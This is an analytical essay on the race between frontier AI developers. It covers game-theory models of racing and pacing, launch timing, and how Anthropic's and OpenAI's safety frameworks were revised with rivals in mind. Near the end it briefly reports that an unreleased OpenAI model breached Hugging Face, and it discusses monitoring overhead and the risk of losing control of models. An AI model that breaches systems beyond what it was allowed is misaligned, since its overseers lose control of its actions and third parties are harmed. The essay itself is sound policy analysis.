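Developers that want a slowdown can therefore benefit from committing to disclose their internal progress. Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedded evaluators of the kind Amodei proposed, such as METR, which tests frontier models. A confidential report to the developer, or a summary published after the model's release, would not shorten the lag.

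Disclosure makes pacing possible in more cases but doesn't guarantee it. Two tied firms can still end up racing at any lag, because neither can reduce the risk by slowing down alone.

Faster detection can even make a slowdown harder. In *Racing to Ruin*, their earlier paper, Fudenberg and Koh treat a decision to stop development as permanent. The first firm to stop falls behind and remains exposed to the risk until its rival notices and stops too. Both firms may race until disaster strikes if detection is slow enough, but both eventually stop in every equilibrium if it is fast enough. However, fast detection also means that a firm loses little by waiting to see whether the other stops first. When firms have only moderate trust in each other's rationality, somewhat faster detection can prevent them from both stopping immediately, while even faster detection makes an immediate joint stop possible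 again.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) gives a formula for how good monitoring must be when two countries agree to hold back and each restarts if it catches the other cheating in time. The formula can be applied to the earlier prisoner's dilemma, in which mutual restraint yields 3, racing alone yields 5 and a race yields 1. A cheater with a 50% chance of being caught in time expects half of 5 plus half of 1, which is 3, so it gains nothing by cheating. Monitoring can therefore sustain restraint even in a prisoner's dilemma, provided that the other side can respond before the cheater has won and that monitoring costs less than both sides gain by avoiding the race.

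Competition law can also forbid rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce or from sharing sensitive business information. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposes new legislation and guidance from regulators to help developers work together on safety.

### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt?

People who think a slowdown is unrealistic often describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, and the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, also describes it this way. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the race is a stag hunt if the danger is great enough.

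The essay responds to two writers. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a country months behind on AGI might be left behind permanently, so any arms control agreement would be very unstable. The commentator Hunter Ash argued in 2026 that AGI can't be deterred the way nuclear weapons can, because a country can keep nuclear weapons unused and fire back if attacked, while a country that has held back from building AGI has nothing to retaliate with. Ash concluded that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%".

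In the essay's model, two equally capable sides each decide whether to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If neither builds it, both get 0. If one or both build it, the first AI may work as intended, in which case its builder wins and the other side loses. Otherwise, it causes doom for everyone. Suppose the payoffs are 1 for winning, -1 for losing and -9 for doom.

| Chance of doom | Build alone | Hold back while the other builds | Both build | Neither builds |
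|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | −1.4 | −0.45 | 0 |
| 20% | −1 | −2.6 | −1.8 | 0 |

Building is better in both rows if the other side builds, but only in the first row if the other side holds back. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when the chance of doom is 5% and a stag hunt when it is 20%. It changes from one to the other when the chance of doom equals the value of winning divided by the sum of that value and the harm from doom. Here doom is 9 times as bad as winning is good, so the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. If doom were 99 times as bad, the threshold would be 1%. Ash's threshold of 50% is correct only if doom is exactly as bad as winning is good.

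The penalty for losing doesn't affect this threshold, as the essay points out, but it does affect how much trust a stag hunt needs. At a 20% chance of doom, each side should hold back if it is at least 44% sure that the other will. If the penalty is 5 instead of 1, it needs to be 71% sure. With a penalty of 1 and an 11% chance of doom, which is near the threshold, each side needs to be about 90% sure. Ash's worry that a rival might build in secret therefore remains serious in a stag hunt. The essay calls verification and assurance the hard part.

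One reader replied that, for someone who cares about how the whole future turns out, winning could be at least as good as doom is bad. The reader added that a leader might hope superintelligence would save them from dying of old age. The essay's author doubted that government officials think this way but accepted that the heads of AI companies might. For such a person, the threshold would be far above 10%, and the race could be a prisoner's dilemma even if they took the danger seriously.

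Replying to another reader, the author noted that the losing side's AI might also cause doom. If that is likely enough and the danger is high, each side would do better to hold back even if the other side built its AI.

Others have made similar arguments about countries. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) calls a race between states to build superintelligence a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. *Against racing to AGI* adds that racing makes opponents more likely to race. This gives countries a reason to hold back in a stag hunt, but not in a prisoner's dilemma, where the opponent would race anyway.

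Firms can race in either game, so developers' behaviour doesn't show which one they are in. Grace (2026) argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that even when people are plainly racing, going fast may not be good for them.

Developers' statements are also weak evidence. In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. He said "I think so," and Amodei said he would prefer that. Taken at face value, these are the preferences of players in a stag hunt. But a developer in a prisoner's dilemma would also want its rivals to pause, so it would have reason to say the same thing.

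Pacing should be easier to agree on than a ban. In the essay's model, firms that hold back give up the prize entirely. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms that pace still earn growing profits, so a yearly disaster rate of 2.5% can be enough to make them prefer pacing, even though they count only their own losses. A developer might therefore face a stag hunt over pacing but a prisoner's dilemma over a permanent ban.

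### Changing the payoffs

Developers don't have to settle which game they are in before trying to make cooperation easier. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, identify five factors that help. Each one affects a developer's choice between holding back and racing, which depends on its payoffs and on the probability *p* that its rival will cooperate:

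- High trust means a high *p*.
- Shared upside means that both gain a lot from cooperating.
- Low exposure means that a developer loses little if it cooperates and its rival doesn't.
- Low advantage means that it gains little by exploiting a careful rival.
- Shared downside means that both suffer if neither cooperates.

Some of these can improve without any change in the technology. Askell and colleagues recommend correcting the beliefs that developers can safely ignore safety risks and that their interests conflict more than they do. OpenAI's summary of their paper suggests that companies build trust by disclosing how much they invest in safety, committing publicly to high standards and developing safety benchmarks together.

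Profit sharing reduces the advantage of defecting and the harm from losing. Bova and colleagues find that their windfall clause, a profit-sharing agreement, works best before a clear leader has emerged. A firm that already expects to win has more to give up by signing. In theory, an early agreement could guarantee full safety and raise every firm's expected payoff.

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes a voluntary scheme that taxes cooperation between labs and spends the money on safety research. A matchmaker finds labs that could benefit from sharing computing power, data or research findings, and charges a fee on each deal. The fee is meant to equal the harm the deal does by speeding up development. Labs would pay the fee if it was less than both their gain from the deal and the cost of arranging it themselves. A lab that went around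 the matchmaker would lose access to future deals.

The scheme first makes labs more capable, so it works only if the safety research has a larger effect. Kapelko shows that it backfires if too much of that research also advances capabilities. Beyond a critical point, each additional deal speeds up the race more than it improves safety. Kapelko proposes measuring how closely each project's results track general capability and funding only the projects below a set limit. The matchmaker would also have to start well before AI became powerful enough to trigger a rush to deploy.

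Another problem is that the fee rises with the size of the possible disaster, while the labs' gain from a deal does not. Suppose labs do five years of safety research before deployment, their value grows by 10% a year, and the model's safety-learning rate is 0.1 a year. Under Kapelko's formulas, the fee then exceeds the labs' gain once the disaster would cost more than about 82% of the two labs' combined value. A global catastrophe would cost far more than that. A fee that covered the full harm would end the deals and leave no money for safety research, while a lower fee would let labs speed up the race without paying for all the danger they add.

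## How does the aim of staying in front shape what developers build and release?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both argued that, even if the race is dangerous, a careful company does more good at the front than by staying out.

### The case for a careful leader

Anthropic calls its position a "calculated bet" in a text quoted by the forum user kouteiheika. It reasons that if powerful AI is coming whatever any one company does, safety-focused labs should be at the frontier rather than leave it to developers who care less about safety.

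Developers expect influence to be one benefit of staying in front. OpenAI wrote in its Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, that it had to be on the "cutting edge" of AI because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic aims to give policymakers a way to manage AI risks across the industry. Governments and rivals take such a plan more seriously when they can't ignore the company's models.

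Staying in front also lets developers study the most capable models, which is the main reason Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives for doing so. Some dangers may appear only in systems close to human level. Some safety methods work only on large models, and others may change as models grow. Paying for access to another company's model isn't enough, because researchers also need to inspect its inner workings and retrain it. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* similarly claims that the company's best safety work came from its most capable models.

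Finally, a lead can give a developer more time for safety work. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a larger lead lets the leader be more careful, but real leads have been short. Suppose that making the next AI system safe takes six months and the leader is two months ahead. The leader can do a third of the work before its rival catches up, and then it faces the same pressure as everyone else. It also had to move fast to get ahead.

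### An argument that every entrant can use

Any company can claim to be the careful one because its founders judge that for themselves, and the argument gives none of them a reason to stay out. Less than three years after OpenAI published its Charter, Amodei left to start Anthropic because he thought Altman was commercialising the technology too quickly, according to DT Next's *For OpenAI’s Altman, Anthropic’s Amodei competition getting deeply personal*.

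Each entrant also shortens the others' leads. Under Armstrong and colleagues' assumptions, adding a third team cuts the leader's average lead by a quarter. A newcomer's arrival makes the other teams less careful, and the newcomer would have to be careful enough to make up for that. It may also speed up the technology it assumed was coming anyway. In *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, Murgia (2026) blames the split between OpenAI and Anthropic for a race-like push towards ever more powerful models.

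A company can also use its influence to serve its own interests. Quartz described an essay by Amodei on AI's dangers as partly a "positioning statement" for Anthropic. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, New York legislator Alex Bores accused technology companies of saying one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states.

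The first two objections have replies. If others are racing anyway, a company that stays out still suffers from any catastrophe, as in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model. A late entrant also does less harm than an early one, since a sixth team cuts the average lead by only a seventh. And a company can try not to speed up its rivals. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it generally didn't publish research that makes AI more capable. In 2022, it had kept its first Claude model for safety research instead of releasing it.

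People inside these companies disagree about whether such care is enough. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), agreed with him about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but acknowledged that it didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

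### OpenAI's promise to assist a rival

In its Charter, OpenAI promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years. This is an unusual answer to the objection that every developer can claim to be the careful one, because if OpenAI means it, the company doesn't insist on winning the race itself.

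In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a believable promise of this kind would make the leader safer by lowering the follower's enmity, which is how much it loses by coming second. In the earlier example, the follower's enmity was 0.5, and a leader 0.2 ahead could choose a safety level of at most 0.4 without giving the follower a reason to overtake. If the enmity fell to 0.2 or less, the leader could choose total safety without giving the follower that reason.

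However, OpenAI left itself wide discretion. It would judge whether a rival was safety-conscious and how close that rival was, and it would settle the details "in case-by-case agreements". When several developers are close together, each can also believe that it will get there first and so never has to step aside.

Altman's *Our principles* (2026), which OpenAI published in April, doesn't mention the promise. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further. He also commits to being open about when and why the company's principles change, but he doesn't explain why he left this one out. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June, so Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, goes a little too far in concluding that OpenAI would no longer step aside. Still,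 a rival deciding how fast to move would have had little reason to count on the promise.

### When a rival's plans move a launch date

OpenAI appears to have released ChatGPT when it did because of a rumour about Anthropic. *Anthropic v. OpenAI*, a Reuters investigation published by The Indian Express, cites people familiar with the matter who said that OpenAI officials had at one point considered launching a chat assistant alongside GPT-4 in March 2023. In mid-November 2022, Altman heard that Anthropic was working on a chatbot and told staff to get one ready as quickly as possible. OpenAI released ChatGPT about two weeks later, on 30 November.

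If this account is right, Anthropic's decision to hold Claude back did not slow OpenAI, which hurried because of a product Anthropic hadn't released. Anthropic began deploying Claude a few months later and says it did so because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

Google's Gemini 3 had a similar effect on OpenAI in late 2025. On 1 December, about two weeks after Google released Gemini 3, Altman declared a "code red" in a memo calling for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, less than a month after GPT-5.1.

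Accounts of that launch date differ. *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 'code red' response to Google is coming next week* cites unnamed sources who said that OpenAI had planned the release for later in December but brought it forward under pressure from competitors. In *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, Kahn (2025) reports that Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that the code red had helped the release but wasn't the reason it came that week. Both accounts could be true. Some customers had been testing the model for several weeks, so OpenAI had probably finished it before the memo and could have launched it sooner without speeding up development.

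It is harder to tell whether OpenAI shortened its safety testing, because neither report gives the length of the tests. The early customers, such as the legal AI company Harvey, were testing how well the model performed. Simo said that OpenAI releases models only when it is confident "that the safety protocols have been followed". The evidence for an earlier date comes from unnamed sources, while OpenAI's own executives deny rushing. ChatGPT's two-week deadline left little time to test the finished product, although OpenAI already had the models behind it.

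The code red also changed what OpenAI worked on. Altman told staff to delay work on advertising and autonomous AI agents, according to Bloomberg. OpenAI then fell behind in coding agents. Greg Brockman, its president, said that the first half of 2026 was "pretty rough" and that in coding "we weren't really even in the conversation", according to Mint's *OpenAI had ‘rough’ first half of year before coding takeoff, Brockman Says*. The delay may not have caused this, because Anthropic was already strong in coding. But a developer that moves staff to match a rival's latest success has fewer people to work on the next product.

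In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI launched models within days of each other. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, according to the technology site 9to5Mac. Two days later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which Brockman called a "generational leap", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026). Anthropic unveiled Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, Reuters reported, and OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Sol and Luna the same day. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol a week later, according to its list of releases.

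Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the AI ranking company Arena, had told Reuters that whenever one of the two released something, he would bet on the other following soon. The September dates fit his view but are weak evidence for it. If Anthropic had picked two days in September at random, there would have been a 22% chance that both fell within two days of one of those three OpenAI launches. The 2022 and 2025 cases are stronger because people with inside knowledge described a change of plan.

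Three days after Astra's launch, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing ahead whatever the consequences "seems absurd" given the stakes. He thought no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. OpenAI held back one update, GPT-6.1 Astra. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, days before Anthropic's share offering, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

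### How public rankings steer investment

Rivals also influence what developers build. According to Reuters, Amodei saw OpenAI's early success with reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and moved researchers onto them around late 2024. OpenAI later put more resources into its coding product, Codex, after Anthropic's Claude Code became popular.

In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) ask whether competition of this kind makes models alike. In their model, each developer divides its spending among several skills, such as coding and mathematics. Users compare models in pairs. A developer's payoff is its average chance of winning these comparisons, weighted by how much each skill counts, minus what it spends. The developer therefore gains only by improving relative to its rivals.

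In one of their examples, two developers compete on two equally weighted skills. Each is good at a different skill and gets only a quarter as much from spending on the other. In equilibrium, each spends one unit on its strong skill and nothing on its weak one, and wins two-thirds of the comparisons on the strong skill and one-third on the weak one, or half overall. Spending a little on the weak skill would return only half the amount spent.

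If both developers were instead equally good at both skills, then under the same formulas each would spend 1.25 units on each skill, or 2.5 in total. Each would still win half the comparisons, as it would if neither had spent anything. The spending would give users better models, but it would give neither developer an advantage over the other.

Raman and colleagues then analyse data from LM Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by asking people which of two answers they prefer. The data cover 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026. New models tended to improve most in the skills where their developers had been furthest behind. A gap 10 points wider was associated with 4.8 points more improvement. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the top model and the tenth shrank by 53%.

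Developers' models still differed in their strengths, however. Google's and Meta's were relatively strong in creative writing and weaker in coding and mathematics, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's showed a different pattern.

Raman and colleagues don't claim that rankings caused any of this. Developers might have been fixing weaknesses that customers complained about, or learning from the same research. Chance could also explain some of the catching up, because a model that scores low through bad luck is usually followed by one that scores higher. But Raman and colleagues find that chance alone doesn't explain the pattern.

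Usage data from OpenRouter, a service that offers many developers' models, suggest that a model doesn't have to be first to sell. Models rated within 150 points of the leader accounted for 70% of use. On the standard scale for such ratings, a model 150 points behind wins about 30% of its comparisons with the leader. According to *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3*, the gap on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index was also small before the code red. GPT-5.1 scored 70 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 73, which GPT-5.2 then matched.

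None of the eight categories that Raman and colleagues analyse measures safety. In their model, developers gain nothing from a skill that has no weight in the ranking, so a developer that cared only about its rank would spend nothing on it. The people who run rankings could give safety some weight, but developers would then have a reason to train their models to pass the safety tests.

### Holding back a product

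Developers sometimes restrict access to some of their models' capabilities. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get Astra's full cyber capabilities. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI offers cybersecurity models to selected customers through its Daybreak programme, and Anthropic does the same with its Mythos models through Project Glasswing. JPMorgan Chase takes part in both programmes, according to Mint.

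Early access to models with hacking skills lets defenders find and repair weaknesses in their software before attackers have the same tools. Altman wrote in his principles that people need to use such models quickly to secure open-source software and critical infrastructure. The size of the developer's lead determines how long defenders have. If open-weight models are as far behind in hacking skills as they are in general capability, defenders have about four months before anyone can download similar tools. A developer with no lead would protect little by restricting its model, because attackers could use another one.

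It is less clear that a lead made these restrictions commercially viable. OpenAI and Anthropic both limited access to their cyber models, so neither was likely to lose many customers to the other. This looks more like the mutual restraint of a stag hunt than a step only the leader could take. OpenAI could also keep selling its new models' other capabilities. Its sales surged after the September launch of GPT-6, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). Early access to the restricted models may also attract large customers such as banks.

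Holding back a whole model can set a developer back much more. When Anthropic kept Claude for research in 2022, it believed Claude was ahead of anything available to the public. ChatGPT then became the fastest-growing consumer application in history, and Anthropic spent about three years catching up with OpenAI, according to Reuters.

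## What happens to written safety commitments when rivals move ahead?

When Anthropic held Claude back in 2022, it had made no public promise to do so. In September 2023 it published rules for such decisions in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes what it will do as its models become more dangerous. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also published safety frameworks, and at a 2024 summit in Seoul many companies promised to write one. These frameworks are largely voluntary, and companies can change their own. Anthropic and OpenAI have both revised theirs to account for what rivals do.

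### Anthropic's promise to pause

Under the original policy, Anthropic had to have certain safeguards in place before its models reached certain levels of capability. If its models improved faster than its safeguards, it would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", according to a passage quoted in the magazine PC Gamer. The commitment applied whether or not other developers took the same precautions.

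Anthropic's promise was less firm than it sounded, because the company could revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. Some critics replied that if Anthropic had meant the promise to depend on rivals, it could have said so from the start.

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records how the text changed. The main revisions were:

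| Date | Version | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 2.0 | Full tests every six months instead of three, and no fixed safety margin between tested and dangerous capability | Frequent tests left less time for good ones, and nobody could yet say how large the margin should be |
| March 2025 | 2.1 | No more promise to define the tests for the next safety level in advance | Dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat levels |
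| May 2025 | 2.2 | Required security no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Theft by a few employees adds little to the risk at this level |
| February 2026 | 3.0 | No more unconditional promise to pause | One careful company can't keep the whole industry safe |
| April 2026 | 3.1 | A statement that Anthropic may still pause whenever it sees fit | Readers had found the text unclear |
| July 2026 | 3.4 | A narrower definition of when AI is speeding up AI research dangerously | The old definition could count a trend that wasn't accelerating |

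Anthropic attributed its 2024 and 2025 changes to testing methods and threats, not competitors. Immature science plausibly explains the changes, because the company had committed to measurements that nobody knew how to make. But competition may have mattered too, since a company in a hurry has more reason to decide that a demanding test isn't worth doing.

### What Anthropic promises now

Since version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic has separated what it plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, it recommends that any developer whose AI can automate AI research make a strong argument that even the best-resourced attackers couldn't use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" these recommendations "unilaterally".

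Its duties to delay now depend on its rivals. They concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic must do |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one | Delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
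| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can argue that catastrophic risk is contained | Delay as needed until its own protections are at least as good |
| It has strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

This leaves out the case in which several developers are close together and at least one can't show that its models are safe. Anthropic then has no clear lead and can't point to strong safety measures at every competitor, so it has no duty to delay. Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts that a leader will cut safety most in this situation.

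Frontier developers seem to be in roughly this situation. Leads are short, and OpenAI's chief scientist doubted that any lab's safety methods were good enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Strong evidence about every rival is also hard to get. If Anthropic had an independent 70% chance of getting it for each of three competitors, it would have only a 34% chance of getting it for all three.

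Some of Anthropic's commitments hold whatever rivals do. It must publish a risk report every three to six months and acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms. It must maintain or improve its current protections against people using its models to make chemical and biological weapons. It also has to keep a public roadmap of safety goals, but it describes the goals as "not hard commitments".

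Anthropic can also do more than its policy requires. In autumn 2026 it delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). But rivals can't rely on voluntary caution as they could on a binding promise.

### Why Anthropic dropped the promise

Anthropic mainly argues that if it paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. It admits that this situation "has not yet arisen" and presents the change as preparation.

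The argument depends on how rivals respond to a pause. In Armstrong and colleagues' two-team example, a binding promise by one team made the other more careful too. Anthropic expects careless rivals to stay careless, which is more plausible when those rivals are still competing with each other.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, reports another reason. Under the old policy, Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. Outsiders could then get a misleading picture of the risk.

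The timing fits this explanation. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0 took effect, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. The company may have changed the rule because its tests could no longer support it, because complying was about to become burdensome, or both.

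Anthropic also blames the lack of regulation, though less directly. It thinks it would be best if third parties decided which developers must argue that their models are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. Without such third parties, each company judges itself and its rivals.

Under the new policy, Anthropic did declare that it had crossed a threshold, which is some evidence that the incentive to stay silent had weakened. *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a newsletter article by Zinner (2026) and a bot co-author, quotes a share-offering document of 10 November. There, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for automated AI research, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't appear to meet the threshold.

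The threshold requires AI capabilities to improve at twice the normal rate, plausibly in large part because AI is automating the research, or Anthropic to expect such improvement. If more computing power and better methods normally make training nine times more effective in a year, twice that rate means an 81-fold gain, or two years' progress in one.

It is unclear whether this declaration activates either duty to delay. Both duties apply to models, and Anthropic hasn't said which future models it means or when it expects them. Even if one is imminent, a duty to delay would apply only if Anthropic had clear evidence that no competitor was close, or strong evidence that all the close ones were safe. The company has made it easier to admit danger, partly by attaching fewer consequences to the admission.

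### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets thresholds for capabilities that could cause severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model above a threshold needs stronger safeguards.

In April 2025 OpenAI added to its written safety commitments that it "may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to rigorously confirm that the risks had changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also have to judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective" (presumably than its rival's).

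Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the update included Max Tegmark, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats from advanced AI. According to The Decoder, the update came soon after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews. That timing makes the update easy to read as permission to lower safety standards when rivals do. The condition that safeguards stay more protective than those of rivals offers limited reassurance, because a company can weaken its safeguards a great deal and still have stronger ones than a rival that has almost none.

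OpenAI's clause is nevertheless stricter than Anthropic's current policy in two respects. OpenAI has to confirm that a rival has released a dangerous system before relaxing its requirements, so they stay in force if it doesn't know what its rivals are doing. Anthropic has no duty to delay if it doesn't know, and a competitor that is merely getting close can also end that duty.

That release may come soon, however. Open-weight models have been only months behind the best closed ones, and anyone who downloads a model can try to remove its safeguards. If dangerous capabilities spread as quickly, OpenAI might soon be able to invoke the clause for each one.

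### When a rival's model makes another less dangerous

Both companies allow for the argument that a model adds little marginal risk if similar models are already available. This can be reasonable for misuse, because someone who wants help making a weapon needs only one model without safeguards. Once such a model exists, refusals by other models achieve less.

The argument is much weaker when the danger is that developers lose control of their own models. If two models each have an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one does is 19%, so the second model adds nearly as much risk as the first.

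Anthropic has put some checks on the use of marginal risk to justify going ahead. If it believes that the industry as a whole is imposing a high risk, and relies partly on this argument, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Normally the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy approve a risk report. When marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, must also approve the report.

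Those checks depend on the trust staying independent. The founders could dissolve the trust if all seven agreed and a majority of voting shareholders supported them, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could "basically ally against the trustee" in a dispute over delaying a model. The company's listing could make such a dispute more likely, since a delay may now hurt the share price.

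### How one defection can release everyone

A company that promises to be careful only while its rivals are careful avoids handing the lead to a less careful rival. Its promise can also discourage that rival from racing in the first place.

Imagine three developers, A, B and C. A and B each promise to hold back as long as both of the others do. C gets a payoff of 3 if all three hold back, 5 if it races alone and 1 if all three race. If A and B held back unconditionally, C would race to get 5 instead of 3. But because their promises are conditional, C expects that if it races, A and B will race too and it will get only 1, so it holds back.

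But C may race anyway, perhaps because it is sure it would win. Suppose a developer that holds back has a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year, and one that races has a 4% chance.

| What happens | Yearly chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| All three hold back | 3.0% |
| C races, A and B hold back | 5.9% |
| C races, which releases A and B | 11.5% |

C's own decision adds about three percentage points. The release of A and B adds almost twice that, even though neither wanted to race.

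A and B could make their promises more durable by agreeing to hold back as long as either of their rivals does. The risk would then stay at 5.9% if C raced, but C would race because it would no longer fear that A and B would race too. With these numbers, the all-or-nothing promise is safer only if the chance that C would race despite the threat is below about 34%. Unlike either promise, a legal penalty on C could both deter it and limit the damage if deterrence fails, because A and B wouldn't have to race to punish it.

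These figures do not account for Anthropic's worry that careful companies would fall behind and contribute less safety research. If they did, C could become more dangerous over time, and this possibility strengthens the case for responding to C.

Mistakes can end a conditional arrangement even if nobody defects. Each of the three companies has to judge two rivals, which makes six judgments a quarter. If each judgment has a 2% chance of wrongly finding that a rival has started racing, the chance of at least one false alarm is 11% in a quarter and 62% within two years. Under the all-or-nothing promise, one false alarm is enough to release everyone. OpenAI's requirement to confirm a change and announce it publicly would help, because the accused company could answer before others reacted.

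Careful behavior can also spread from one company to another. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls this a "race to the top", in which responsible practices attract talent and lead other companies to copy them. Anthropic's original policy may have had this effect, since similar frameworks followed it. Weaker promises might spread too. OpenAI added its clause about rivals ten months before Anthropic made its duties depend on rivals, although there is no evidence that Anthropic copied OpenAI.

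### Whether companies do what they wrote

Anthropic reviewed its own compliance after the policy's first year and found four shortcomings:

- It finished one round of tests three days late.
- It replaced some of the specified test tasks without first updating the policy.
- Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, so they could have made the model look less capable than it was.
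- It hadn't designed the tests in one area to establish the safety margin that the policy called for.

Anthropic judged that these departures from its policy posed minimal risk. It dealt with the first, second and fourth by changing the policy, including by doubling the time between tests. The changes may have produced better tests, but they also show that compliance is a limited measure, because a company can improve its record by lowering the standard.

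In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic estimated that its AI progress had accelerated by less than the factor of two that its threshold requires. The outside evaluator METR read the unredacted report and thought the public version understated the acceleration, according to Zinner. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures and considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't.

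Competition also limits what the public can check. Anthropic told METR that it made redactions to remove information that could speed up other developers. The redactions covered forecasts for future models, the kind of evidence Anthropic based its November declaration on. Keeping this information from rivals may be sensible, but it leaves readers unable to judge the declaration for themselves.

Anthropic has met some of its roadmap goals early. In February 2026 it gave itself until January 2027 to become as good at finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons safeguards as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it achieved this in October. Anthropic chose the goal and assessed the result itself, so meeting it early is better evidence of effort than of safety.

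In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI declared Astra its first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity under its framework, which required stronger safeguards before release. Companies under pressure therefore don't always understate what their models can do. However, admitting that a model has exceptional hacking skills also advertises it to customers who want help with defence.

### OpenAI's stricter rules

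By August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. The immediate causes were Astra's capabilities and a breach of the AI company Hugging Face by another unreleased OpenAI model, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). That is a considerable burden when both OpenAI and its rivals are short of computing power.

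In November, OpenAI described stricter procedures in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It now trains frontier models without live internet access. A model must pass a safety review before employees can use it for practical work, and another before its release to customers. OpenAI acknowledges that these procedures slow its releases. It keeps some discretion by saying only that its internal safety group and a board committee "may" review and oversee these decisions.

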